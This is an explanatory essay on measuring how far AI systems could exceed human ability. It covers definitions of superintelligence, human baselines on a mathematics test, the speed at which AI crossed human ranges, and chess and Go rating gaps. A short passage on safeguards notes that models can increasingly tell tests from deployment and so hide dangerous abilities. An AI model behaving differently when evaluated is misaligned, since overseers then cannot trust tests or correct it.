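# How far beyond human ability could AI trained on human knowledge go, and why is it hard to judge?

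## What superhuman means and how a capability gap is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text and can then produce its own, including essays, computer code and mathematical proofs. People wrote most of the text it first learns from. No one knows how far beyond human ability this kind of training can take a system, and the question is hard partly because "superhuman" has several meanings. It can mean better than a typical adult, better than the best specialist alive, or better than a company of ten thousand specialists. The human baseline is the person or group an AI system is compared with, and the capability gap is the difference in their performance on a stated task. The human range runs from a beginner to the best living person. Superintelligence usually means a system far above the best humans on virtually all cognitive tasks.

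### How developers make a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers collect text from across the internet, filter it, and cut it into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each position in the text, it produces a probability for every token that might follow.

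Loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, the loss at that position is −ln p, and developers average this over the whole text. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 there, while a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The loss treats true and false sentences alike, and the model learns chemistry or chess only because that knowledge helps it predict what people wrote.

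A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They usually start with examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. For many tasks, people score the answers. In mathematics and programming, the scores can come from a verifier, which is anything that can score an answer without human judgement, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. A verifier can reward a correct answer that no human rater would have recognised as good.

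Developers can also use more computation when running a model. The model then writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering, which lets it break a problem into parts and compare alternatives. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from this extra computation and from the later training stages, and less from size alone.

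A model has no single score, because its performance depends on how long it may work and which tools it has. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools. They concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### Which task, and which people

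An AI system's abilities vary so much from task to task that no single gap describes the whole system. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". Early in 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed systems that answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Any measurement of a gap therefore has to specify the task first. The choice of people to compare the system with matters just as much, and most definitions differ on that choice.

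Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the field's traditional name for a machine with broadly human abilities, but definitions differ on how capable it must be. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, requires roughly the ability of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A system could match the median adult at everything and still fall short of OpenAI's definition, because people who do a job for pay are usually much better at it than the median adult.

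Some researchers have tried to replace the single threshold with a scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rank systems by percentile: "Competent" from the 50th percentile, "Expert" from the 90th, "Exceptional" from the 99th, and "Superhuman" for a system that outperforms everyone. They compare systems only with adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate people. Burnell and colleagues would instead recruit a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system at the 99th percentile of that sample in mathematics might still fall below the median working mathematician.

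Neither scale can distinguish between systems that outperform every human. A percentile is the share of people a system beats, so it can't rise once the system beats everyone. Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, at their highest level for that one task, and a system a thousand times better would get the same rating. Percentiles therefore work well within the human range but can't measure how far beyond it a system is.

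Even inside the range, the measurements are often poor. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that comparisons on language tests tended to favour the systems, and concluded that the evidence supported neither a claim of superhuman performance nor the opposite claim. Models have advanced a long way since then, but human baselines are still poorly reported. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines and judged the usual methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 tests of how well models answer questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated how much time its human participants had.

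### One mathematics test, several gaps

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that run from upper-undergraduate exercises to questions that winners of the Fields Medal find hard. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI, which created it, gathered about forty strong students and specialists at MIT and split them into eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours, with internet access, for 23 problems. Epoch set the same problems to o4-mini, an OpenAI model and at that time the leading system on the test. The model scored 22%. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the human results, from which the gaps follow by subtraction:

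| Human baseline | Human score | Gap for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | not measured; presumably near 0% | about +22 points |
| Average team | 19% | +3 points |
| Best team | 26% | −4 points |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% | −13 points |

The best team stands in here for the best expert, which is somewhat generous because four or five people know more fields than one. The pooled score, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, is the closest measure in the data to what an organisation could do. It is a weak one, because the teams worked separately and stopped after half a day. A single problem was worth more than four points, so the model's gaps to the average team and the best team could both be due to chance. Even so, the same score was far above one reasonable baseline and well below another.

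Epoch then tried to estimate a baseline for the full test, which has a smaller share of research-level problems than the competition had. Reweighting the results raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. The same correction implied that o4-mini should score about 37% on the full test, but it had scored 19%. Epoch's writer doubted that the adjustment was sound.

Models have since far exceeded these numbers. In 2026, Epoch measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on the original three tiers of difficulty and 88% on a harder fourth, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the fourth tier.

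Those scores are far higher than any MIT team's, but they can't show a lead over mathematicians as a profession. Mathematicians wrote the problems and the answer key, so the profession would, by definition, score 100% given enough time. An exam like this can show that AI is ahead of individuals, or faster, but showing a lead in correctness over everyone requires tasks whose answers nobody has yet, such as open research problems. AI systems have now helped solve some of these.

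### Two bars for superintelligence

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as any mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". This specifies how broad the mind's abilities must be but leaves the standard of comparison unclear, since "humans" could mean one person or a whole institution.

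Bostrom went on to distinguish three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide *Superintelligence 5: Forms of Superintelligence* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on problems that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things other animals cannot. Grace compares the three forms to the ways a baker might improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. To show how speed differs from numbers, she gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person would.

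The three forms of superintelligence call for different measurements. A pure speed superintelligence would do no better on an untimed exam than the person it resembles, so the gap would show only if the exam measured time. A collective superintelligence might far outperform any individual but only match a large firm. Giving humans more time and more colleagues would not close the gap with a quality superintelligence. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually produce the others, so over a long enough period they could all accomplish the same things.

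Genewein and colleagues set a more demanding bar. Their artificial superintelligence, or ASI, must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must also finish about ten or more times faster. With 20,000 experts, it would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work in about one year. It has to beat groups of this size, comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation, on virtually all tasks. A machine that outperformed every living person could meet a natural reading of Bostrom's definition but fall well short of this one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead measures capability against the distance between professionals and the best experts.

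Nobody can run the DeepMind comparison as an experiment. The closest substitute is the historical record of what large fields achieved in a decade, but that record has no controls and includes few problems that so many people worked on at once. The comparison is therefore much more useful for explaining what someone means by superintelligence than for detecting it.

A measure that doesn't refer to people would avoid the problem of choosing a human baseline. One such measure is the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle specify. Each task's weight halves with every additional bit in the shortest program that describes it, so simple tasks count for more. AGI and ASI sit at different points on the score's continuous scale. But the score is impossible to compute, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as conceptual support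 for their informal, human-relative definitions.

### The baseline moves

People become more capable as their tools, textbooks and education improve, which is a problem for every definition that refers to human performance. The DeepMind bar addresses this by specifying the technology of 2010. In the extreme case, Genewein and colleagues point out, humans could always match a superintelligence by first building one and giving it the task. Fixing the date rules that out, since ten years from a 2010 starting point would not be enough to build one.

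The MIT competition had a small version of the same rule. Participants could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI. If Epoch had allowed it, any team could have submitted o4-mini's answers, and the model's lead over the average team would have disappeared even though neither the model nor the people had changed.

Whether to freeze the tools depends on the purpose of the comparison. A fixed baseline makes results from different years comparable. For practical decisions, it is often better to compare AI with people using today's tools. Morris and colleagues, for example, say a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that lets people use all their tools, including AI. Under this definition, a system is an ASI once it performs virtually the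 same alone as it does with a large group of people. They set this definition aside because it may set a considerably higher bar and could lead readers to conclude wrongly that people would no longer matter. People would still be needed to direct the system's work toward ends they find worthwhile.

### Choosing safeguards in advance

The size of the gap matters for catastrophic risk because people must decide on safeguards before they can observe what a system can do. A developer who secures a network against the best human intruders, or relies on experts to check a model's plans, assumes a limit on how far the model exceeds those people. If that assumption is wrong, the first clear evidence may be the failure of the safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not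 work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Testing before release only partly helps, because test results do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. Models can also increasingly tell a test from deployment, which can hide a dangerous ability. Finally, testers have to think of an ability before they can look for it, and that becomes harder the further the system is beyond them.

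## Why the human scale misleads intuition

People learn what intelligence looks like mostly from other people, so they tend to put the cleverest person they can name at the top of the scale. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that this habit makes the possible range of minds look much smaller than it is. Nick Bostrom later took up the argument, and it is now a common reason for expecting AI to go far past human ability.

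### From the village idiot to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky described two drawings from his lectures. One is a line with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right, which is the scale of everyday life. In the other, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end of a line that continues far past them. He put the two people close together because their brains have the same parts, and any genetic differences between them are minor compared with those separating either from a chimpanzee.

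When Yudkowsky showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky had been imagining planet-sized computers at the right end. He admitted that these images came from science fiction and that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy, but he thought they helped people picture minds outside their own experience.

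Bostrom turned the drawing into a prediction about timing. In a 2015 talk, excerpted by the Cambridge research centre CSER in *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, he expected AI to take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. It would then pass the physicist Ed Witten within moments, and progress would not stop at human level.

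Someone could accept that abilities far beyond the best human's are possible and still doubt that AI will cross the human range quickly. The drawing makes these claims easy to conflate because its line has no units. Yudkowsky measured distance by how much brain designs differ, but a forecast of when AI will pass the best humans depends on how much work it takes to get a machine from one level to the next.

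### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts (2020), a group that studies the future of AI, estimated how long machines took to get from the bottom of the human range to the top, or near it, in several tasks:

| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the highest human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | beginner, about 1956 | superhuman, 1994 | about 38 |
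| Go | beginner, before 1987 | superhuman, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Chess programs took about half a century to cross the human range, unlike Bostrom's train, which speeds through it. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program played at about beginner level in 1957, with a rating of around 800 on Elo, the usual scale for chess players. Machines therefore spent almost no time below the human range. In 2006, a program called Rybka had a rating of 2902, above the human record of 2882. The 1957 rating comes from a chart with no stated source, but even with an error of ten years, the crossing would have taken about four decades.

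AI also crossed the human range slowly in draughts and Go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the end of the draughts crossing to 1994. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) could establish only that programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987, so thirty years is a minimum for the Go crossing.

Image labelling fits Bostrom's picture much better. Programs took over 14 years to match untrained people and then three more to pass a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). But the human range is narrow there because of how it was defined. Its lower end is the median score of five volunteers, who labelled 81% of images correctly when allowed five guesses for each. Its upper end is the score of one annotator, who practised on a few hundred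 images and then labelled 94.9% correctly. The range includes no world-class expert because nobody trains for years to label photographs.

How quickly AI seems to cross the human range also depends on which part of the range one watches, and steady progress can look sudden to someone who follows only professional play. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took about six months to get from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, machines took two or three years to get from the level of a weaker champion past the best player, though AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* guesses that crossing the whole human range took at least a decade.

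These cases all involve programs built for one task, most of them before modern neural networks, so they are weak evidence that today's models will improve slowly. Progress on FrontierMath, the mathematics test described earlier, suggests the opposite. In about a year, the best models went from below Epoch AI's rough estimate for an average human team to well above its estimate for all eight teams pooled, though the range between those estimates covers only the upper part of human ability.

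The record leaves open whether the similarity of human brains means AI should cross the range of human ability quickly. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argued that it does not. She imagined a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon to repair, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. An inventor whose first car is just as slow might need two centuries to build a fast one. Similarly, a less able person may have a damaged copy of a genius's design, perhaps because of harmful mutations, while engineers starting from nothing have no such design to repair. Grace added that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI did not quickly surpass living humans after matching dead ones.

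Her argument weakens the inference from similar brains to fast progress, but it doesn't show that Einstein is near the top of the possible range. AI Impacts likewise found that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range below it, but didn't examine how far the range above it extends.

Another argument that intelligence could go far beyond ours is that people build spacecraft and chimpanzees don't, which suggests that the range of possible intelligence is very wide. The forum essay *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests instead that humans may be only somewhat cleverer than other primates and owe most of their lead to language, a gain that might not be repeatable. One commenter replied that human language is probably a crude way to pass on knowledge, since our ancestors took over the world as soon as they were barely able to. Both the essay's explanation and the reply are speculative,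 but the essay weakens the case for a vast range of intelligence above ours based on the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

### How people misjudge growth and large quantities

Someone who accepts that AI could far exceed human ability may still misjudge how fast it will improve. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year. It reaches 10 after one year, 100 after two and 1,000 after three. Someone who sees the first year's gain of 9 and assumes the same gain every year expects 1 + 3 × 9 = 28 after three years.

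People tend to underestimate such growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a later paper by Wagenaar and a colleague, restates the result as a formula. For a true series y = e^(bx), people's answers followed αe^(βbx), with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2, meaning that people typically used less than a fifth of the exponent. In the tenfold example, someone with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 would treat yearly growth of 10 times as growth of 10^0.2, or about 1.6 times, and would expect only about 4 after three years, which is even lower than the straight-line guess.

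In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) found the same bias in 227 students at Swiss universities, none of whom were studying science, engineering or mathematics. They ran the experiment in March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about exponential growth. They told one group that a country had 974 infections, growing by 26% a day, and asked how many it would have after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000, and 90% of the group guessed too low. A straight-line projection would have given about 8,600, so the typical student allowed for only a little compounding.

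Knowing about the bias did not prevent it, since 83% of that group believed that most other participants had guessed too low. Changing the wording helped more. Another group read that infections doubled every three days, practically the same growth, and gave a median answer of 256,000. The type of graph also matters. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 participants underestimated growth most on ordinary axes. Some of their predictions were close to correct on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

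Two other habits could keep estimates close to familiar values. One is anchoring, in which a starting number pulls a guess towards itself even if it is irrelevant. In a classic experiment reported in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. The other habit is scope insensitivity, or reacting in much the same way to quantities of very different sizes. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reported four studies in which people had trouble with the difference between millions and billions in government budgets.

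If people anchor on Einstein, they may adjust upwards too little. But none of these experiments asked about superintelligence. They tested judgements of growth and quantity, and they bear only indirectly on judgements about AI, because ability need not grow the way infections do. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this point in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He saw exponential growth in the resources going into AI but not in the resulting intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading believer in exponential progress, told him that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation. If so, a straight-line forecast of ability might be about right. How progress looks also depends on the measure, because a test score has to flatten as it nears 100%, while the length of the tasks a system can finish has no such ceiling.

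### Intelligence as a cure-all

People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that enough intelligence can solve any problem, which Kelly calls "thinkism". He argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because much of the necessary data won't exist until someone runs the experiments.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a similar doubt about power, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis replied that the increase before humans was much larger and had no such effect.

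Some limits on prediction apply however intelligent the forecaster is. Small errors in weather measurements grow over time, and more thinking can't replace missing observations. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), accepted such limits but saw no reason to believe that humans are close to them. Both points seem right. A system might be far better than any biologist at choosing experiments and still have to wait for the cells to grow.

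### One dimension or many

Kelly's more basic objection is that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence has many dimensions. He doubts anyone could correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is bad at most of what people do well.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make this argument more carefully. To place minds on one line, someone has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each counts, and combine the results. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable formula would give a very different number. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, nobody can draw Yudkowsky's line to scale.

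The usual reply is that a system can be ahead on many dimensions at once. Suppose a machine scores 9, 8 and 7 on three tasks, and a person scores 5, 6 and 4. The machine is ahead however one weights the tasks. The squirrel and the human are each ahead on something, so their ranking depends on what one counts. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes a case like the machine's. Its phrase "virtually all domains" allows a few exceptions, but they would change the ranking only if someone weighted them very heavily.

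Kelly grants part of this, predicting in the Technium essay that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better", because every design involves trade-offs. This is an engineering claim, and it is weaker than the claim that "smarter" has no meaning. Trade-offs are a good reason to expect a specialised program to beat a general one built with the same resources. But they are not a reason to expect humans to beat the general one, since it can lose to the best chess program and still beat every human player.

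Others argue that because intelligence has many dimensions, human ability is too low a bar. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects human ability as the natural reference point for AI. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because writing a program that plays far better is not particularly hard. In their view, people think their own intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

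Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This is an improvement for tasks that no human can perform, but the definition still includes exceeding humans, so someone has to choose which humans. Learning speed will also differ from task to task, so someone has to decide which tasks count, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to define a useful one.

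So the objection doesn't show that nothing could be smarter than humans, but it does rule out a single number for how much smarter. It also limits what we can infer about a system's ability at one task from its performance on another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a high IQ-test score doesn't establish broad ability in an AI system, and that a silly mistake doesn't disprove it. A system also doesn't have to resemble a person at any stage. It could be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others until shortly before it leads on nearly all of them.

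## What chess and Go show about predicting a stronger player

Chess programs have been better than any person for about twenty years, and Go programs for about ten, so the two games offer the best available record of how well people predict, measure and learn from a player stronger than themselves.

### Predicting the result without the moves

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" because careful extrapolation soon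 led them to minds they could not imagine.

Yudkowsky and Arbital apply the writer's problem to chess. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict the exact move Deep Blue would choose in any position could play exactly as well by making those moves. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all of its moves. That includes its programmers, who gave up the ability to foresee its play when they made it better than themselves.

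A person could in principle do all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand, as a reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected. But that person would be running Deep Blue on paper, and would play as well as it did, only slowly. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second without sleep would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

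By this argument, a weaker player can't predict every move a stronger player makes. They might still predict most of them, since many moves are obvious, such as recapturing a piece. But the moves that decide a game tend to be the ones a weaker player would miss.

Unpredictable moves don't show that a player is strong, since random moves are also hard to predict. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is stronger than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only look for the best move, and so makes the same guess for both. But the weak player expects Kasparov to win, so the belief does affect predictions about the result. Yudkowsky compared this to being driven to the airport by a friend through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict the turns but can confidently predict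 that they will reach the airport.

Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities that an observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. If the observer gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, RandomBlue plays each of them 5% of the time. The observer's forecast for the next move is then the same for both programs, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue also suggests a good idea that the observer overlooked, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

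So someone can know a good deal about a stronger player if they know what it is trying to achieve and that it is good at achieving it. A stronger player can still find moves that surprise them, except, according to Arbital, in very simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, for example, no intelligence could surprise people with a better move, because they already know the best play.

### What a rating gap predicts

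The Elo system puts numbers on the forecast that the stronger player will win. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A gap of 1,200 points gives 0.999. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten but changes the score less and less, so a long match between very unequal players says little about how unequal they are.

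Elo ratings, unlike percentiles, can measure strength beyond the human range because programs that never lose to people do lose to each other. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, calculated its May ratings for fast games from nearly two million games between 2,782 programs. The leader, Stockfish 17.1 running on eight processors, was rated 3792. That is 910 points above Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882 and gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.995, so Carlsen at his peak could hope for about one draw in 95 games.

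That calculation subtracts ratings from two separate pools. Carlsen earned his rating against people, and Stockfish earned its rating against programs. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so CCRL could add 300 points to every program without changing any prediction on its list, but the gap to Carlsen would grow from 910 to 1,210. In September 2026, CCRL gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on a list for Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Stockfish 18 is a newer version, but most of the 300-point increase probably comes from the change of list. No one seriously doubts that Stockfish would beat Carlsen, but the estimated gap between them could easily be wrong by a few hundred points.

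Elo also reduces skill to a single number. A post on the blog apriiori (2025), *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, quotes a short story in which a character describes a rating gap as a summary of many small differences in skill, most of them favoring the same player, weighted by the positions the two players are likely to reach. A player with a much higher rating could therefore be worse in some kinds of position, and this weakness would barely affect the rating if those positions were rare.

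### The rating of perfect chess

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, avoids the problem of separate pools by rating moves instead of results. A chess program works out how much worse each of a player's moves was than the best one available. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used players with known Elo ratings to find how move quality corresponds to rating. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, then fitted a straight line:

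rating = 3571 − 15413 × average error

The error is measured in units based on the value of a pawn, scaled down when one side is far ahead. Players rated 2700 had an average error of 0.0572, which corresponds to a rating of 2689 on the line. A player who made no errors would be rated 3571, so Regan put the rating for perfect play at under 3600.

He checked this with the Elo formula. If a player rated 2800 drew one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, their expected score would be 0.01 per game. That corresponds to a rating gap of about 800 points, which again puts perfect play at about 3600.

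Stockfish's CCRL rating is now 221 points above Regan's estimate for perfect play. If the two rating scales matched, Stockfish would score about 78% against a perfect player, but nobody can score more than 50% against one over equal numbers of games with White and Black. So either Regan's estimate was too low or the scales don't match, and probably both are true.

Regan returned to the question in course notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). His methods gave very different answers:

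| Method | Rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Zero average error, straight line, games from July to December 2024 | 3193 |
| Zero average error, curved line, games from January 2025 | about 3500 |
| Always choosing the analysing program's favourite move | above 5000 |
| Assuming Stockfish 17 scores at least 25% against any opponent | 3800s at most |

The figure above 5000 is the least believable, because leading programs agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, and a perfect player would not always agree with one of them. The last row follows from the Elo formula, in which a score of 25% means a gap of about 190 points. Regan thought it plausible that the best programs already score that well if they vary their play a little, but nobody has proved it. He settled on a range of 3500 to 4000.

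He also warned that his data become unreliable above about 3100, because the program that grades the moves plays at only about 3100 to 3200. It can't reliably detect mistakes that it would also make. The same problem arises whenever a weaker judge measures a stronger player, and it gets worse at the levels of play that matter most for judging headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible.

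If Regan's upper range is right, the best chess programs are within a few hundred points of the ceiling. But a rating reflects only results. Most experts believe chess is a draw with best play, so a perfect player might often draw with a program that merely avoids mistakes that would lose the game.

### How many stones God would give

Go has a more natural way to measure a large gap in strength. The weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game starts, and players describe the gap by the number of stones that makes the game even.

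Before strong programs existed, Go professionals liked to speculate about playing against God, meaning a player who never made a mistake. According to Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, most Korean players of the highest rank believed they could compete against God with some handicap. BobMyers's forum post *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (2005) relays estimates from Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*, most of which put God three ranks above the top professionals. One professional reportedly would not bet his life on a game against God with a handicap of fewer than four stones.

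DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor beat Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both without giving their opponent a handicap. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, then won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. These scores seem to show that professionals had badly underestimated how much stronger than them a player could be.

But a gap of only a few handicap stones can produce a lopsided score. According to BobMyers, the American Go Association's rating system assumes that a player one stone stronger wins 83% of even games and a player two stones stronger wins 97%. Those rates correspond to Elo gaps of about 275 and 600 points. A player who wins 97% of games has about a 5% chance of winning a hundred in a row, so a gap of three stones or so could easily produce a score of 100–0. This conversion is rough, because BobMyers thought the association's percentages seemed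 high and the value of a stone may differ among the strongest players.

A match in July 2026 tested the handicap more directly. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked player in the world, played KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Two stones are worth a lead of about 17 points, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The time rules also favoured Shin, who had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers chose the handicap and extra time to give both sides an equal chance, since people can no longer compete on even terms.

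Three games are too few to establish the size of the gap, and other evidence suggests it is slightly larger than two stones. Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes a player who lost with two stones and barely won a later match in which he had unlimited time and the program had 20 seconds a move. Perfect play must also be at least as strong as KataGo, and KataGo would play better with more time. Shin also developed as a player alongside these programs, so he is probably stronger than the professionals who made the old guesses.

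Even with these allowances, the estimate of three or four stones against God doesn't look foolish. It may turn out to be too low, but nothing in the match shows that it was wildly wrong. In 2026, the experts overestimated the AI's advantage. Before the match, people in the Go world thought a single win for Shin would count as a success, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

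The same gap can therefore look overwhelming in win rate and modest in points. The best human almost never beats the AI in an even game of Go, but a head start worth about 17 points, on a board with 361 intersections, is enough to make the game competitive.

### What people have learned from the programs

Professionals seem to have been more mistaken about which moves were good than about how many handicap stones they would need. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice.

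The quality of professional Go players' moves had changed little for decades but improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also tried novel moves more often, and these were better than earlier novel moves. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

The study has no control group of professionals who never saw a program, so it can't rule out other causes, though the timing makes the programs by far the most likely one. It also doesn't show how much the players understood. A professional who memorised the openings a program plays most often would score well on this test, because a similar program marks the moves.

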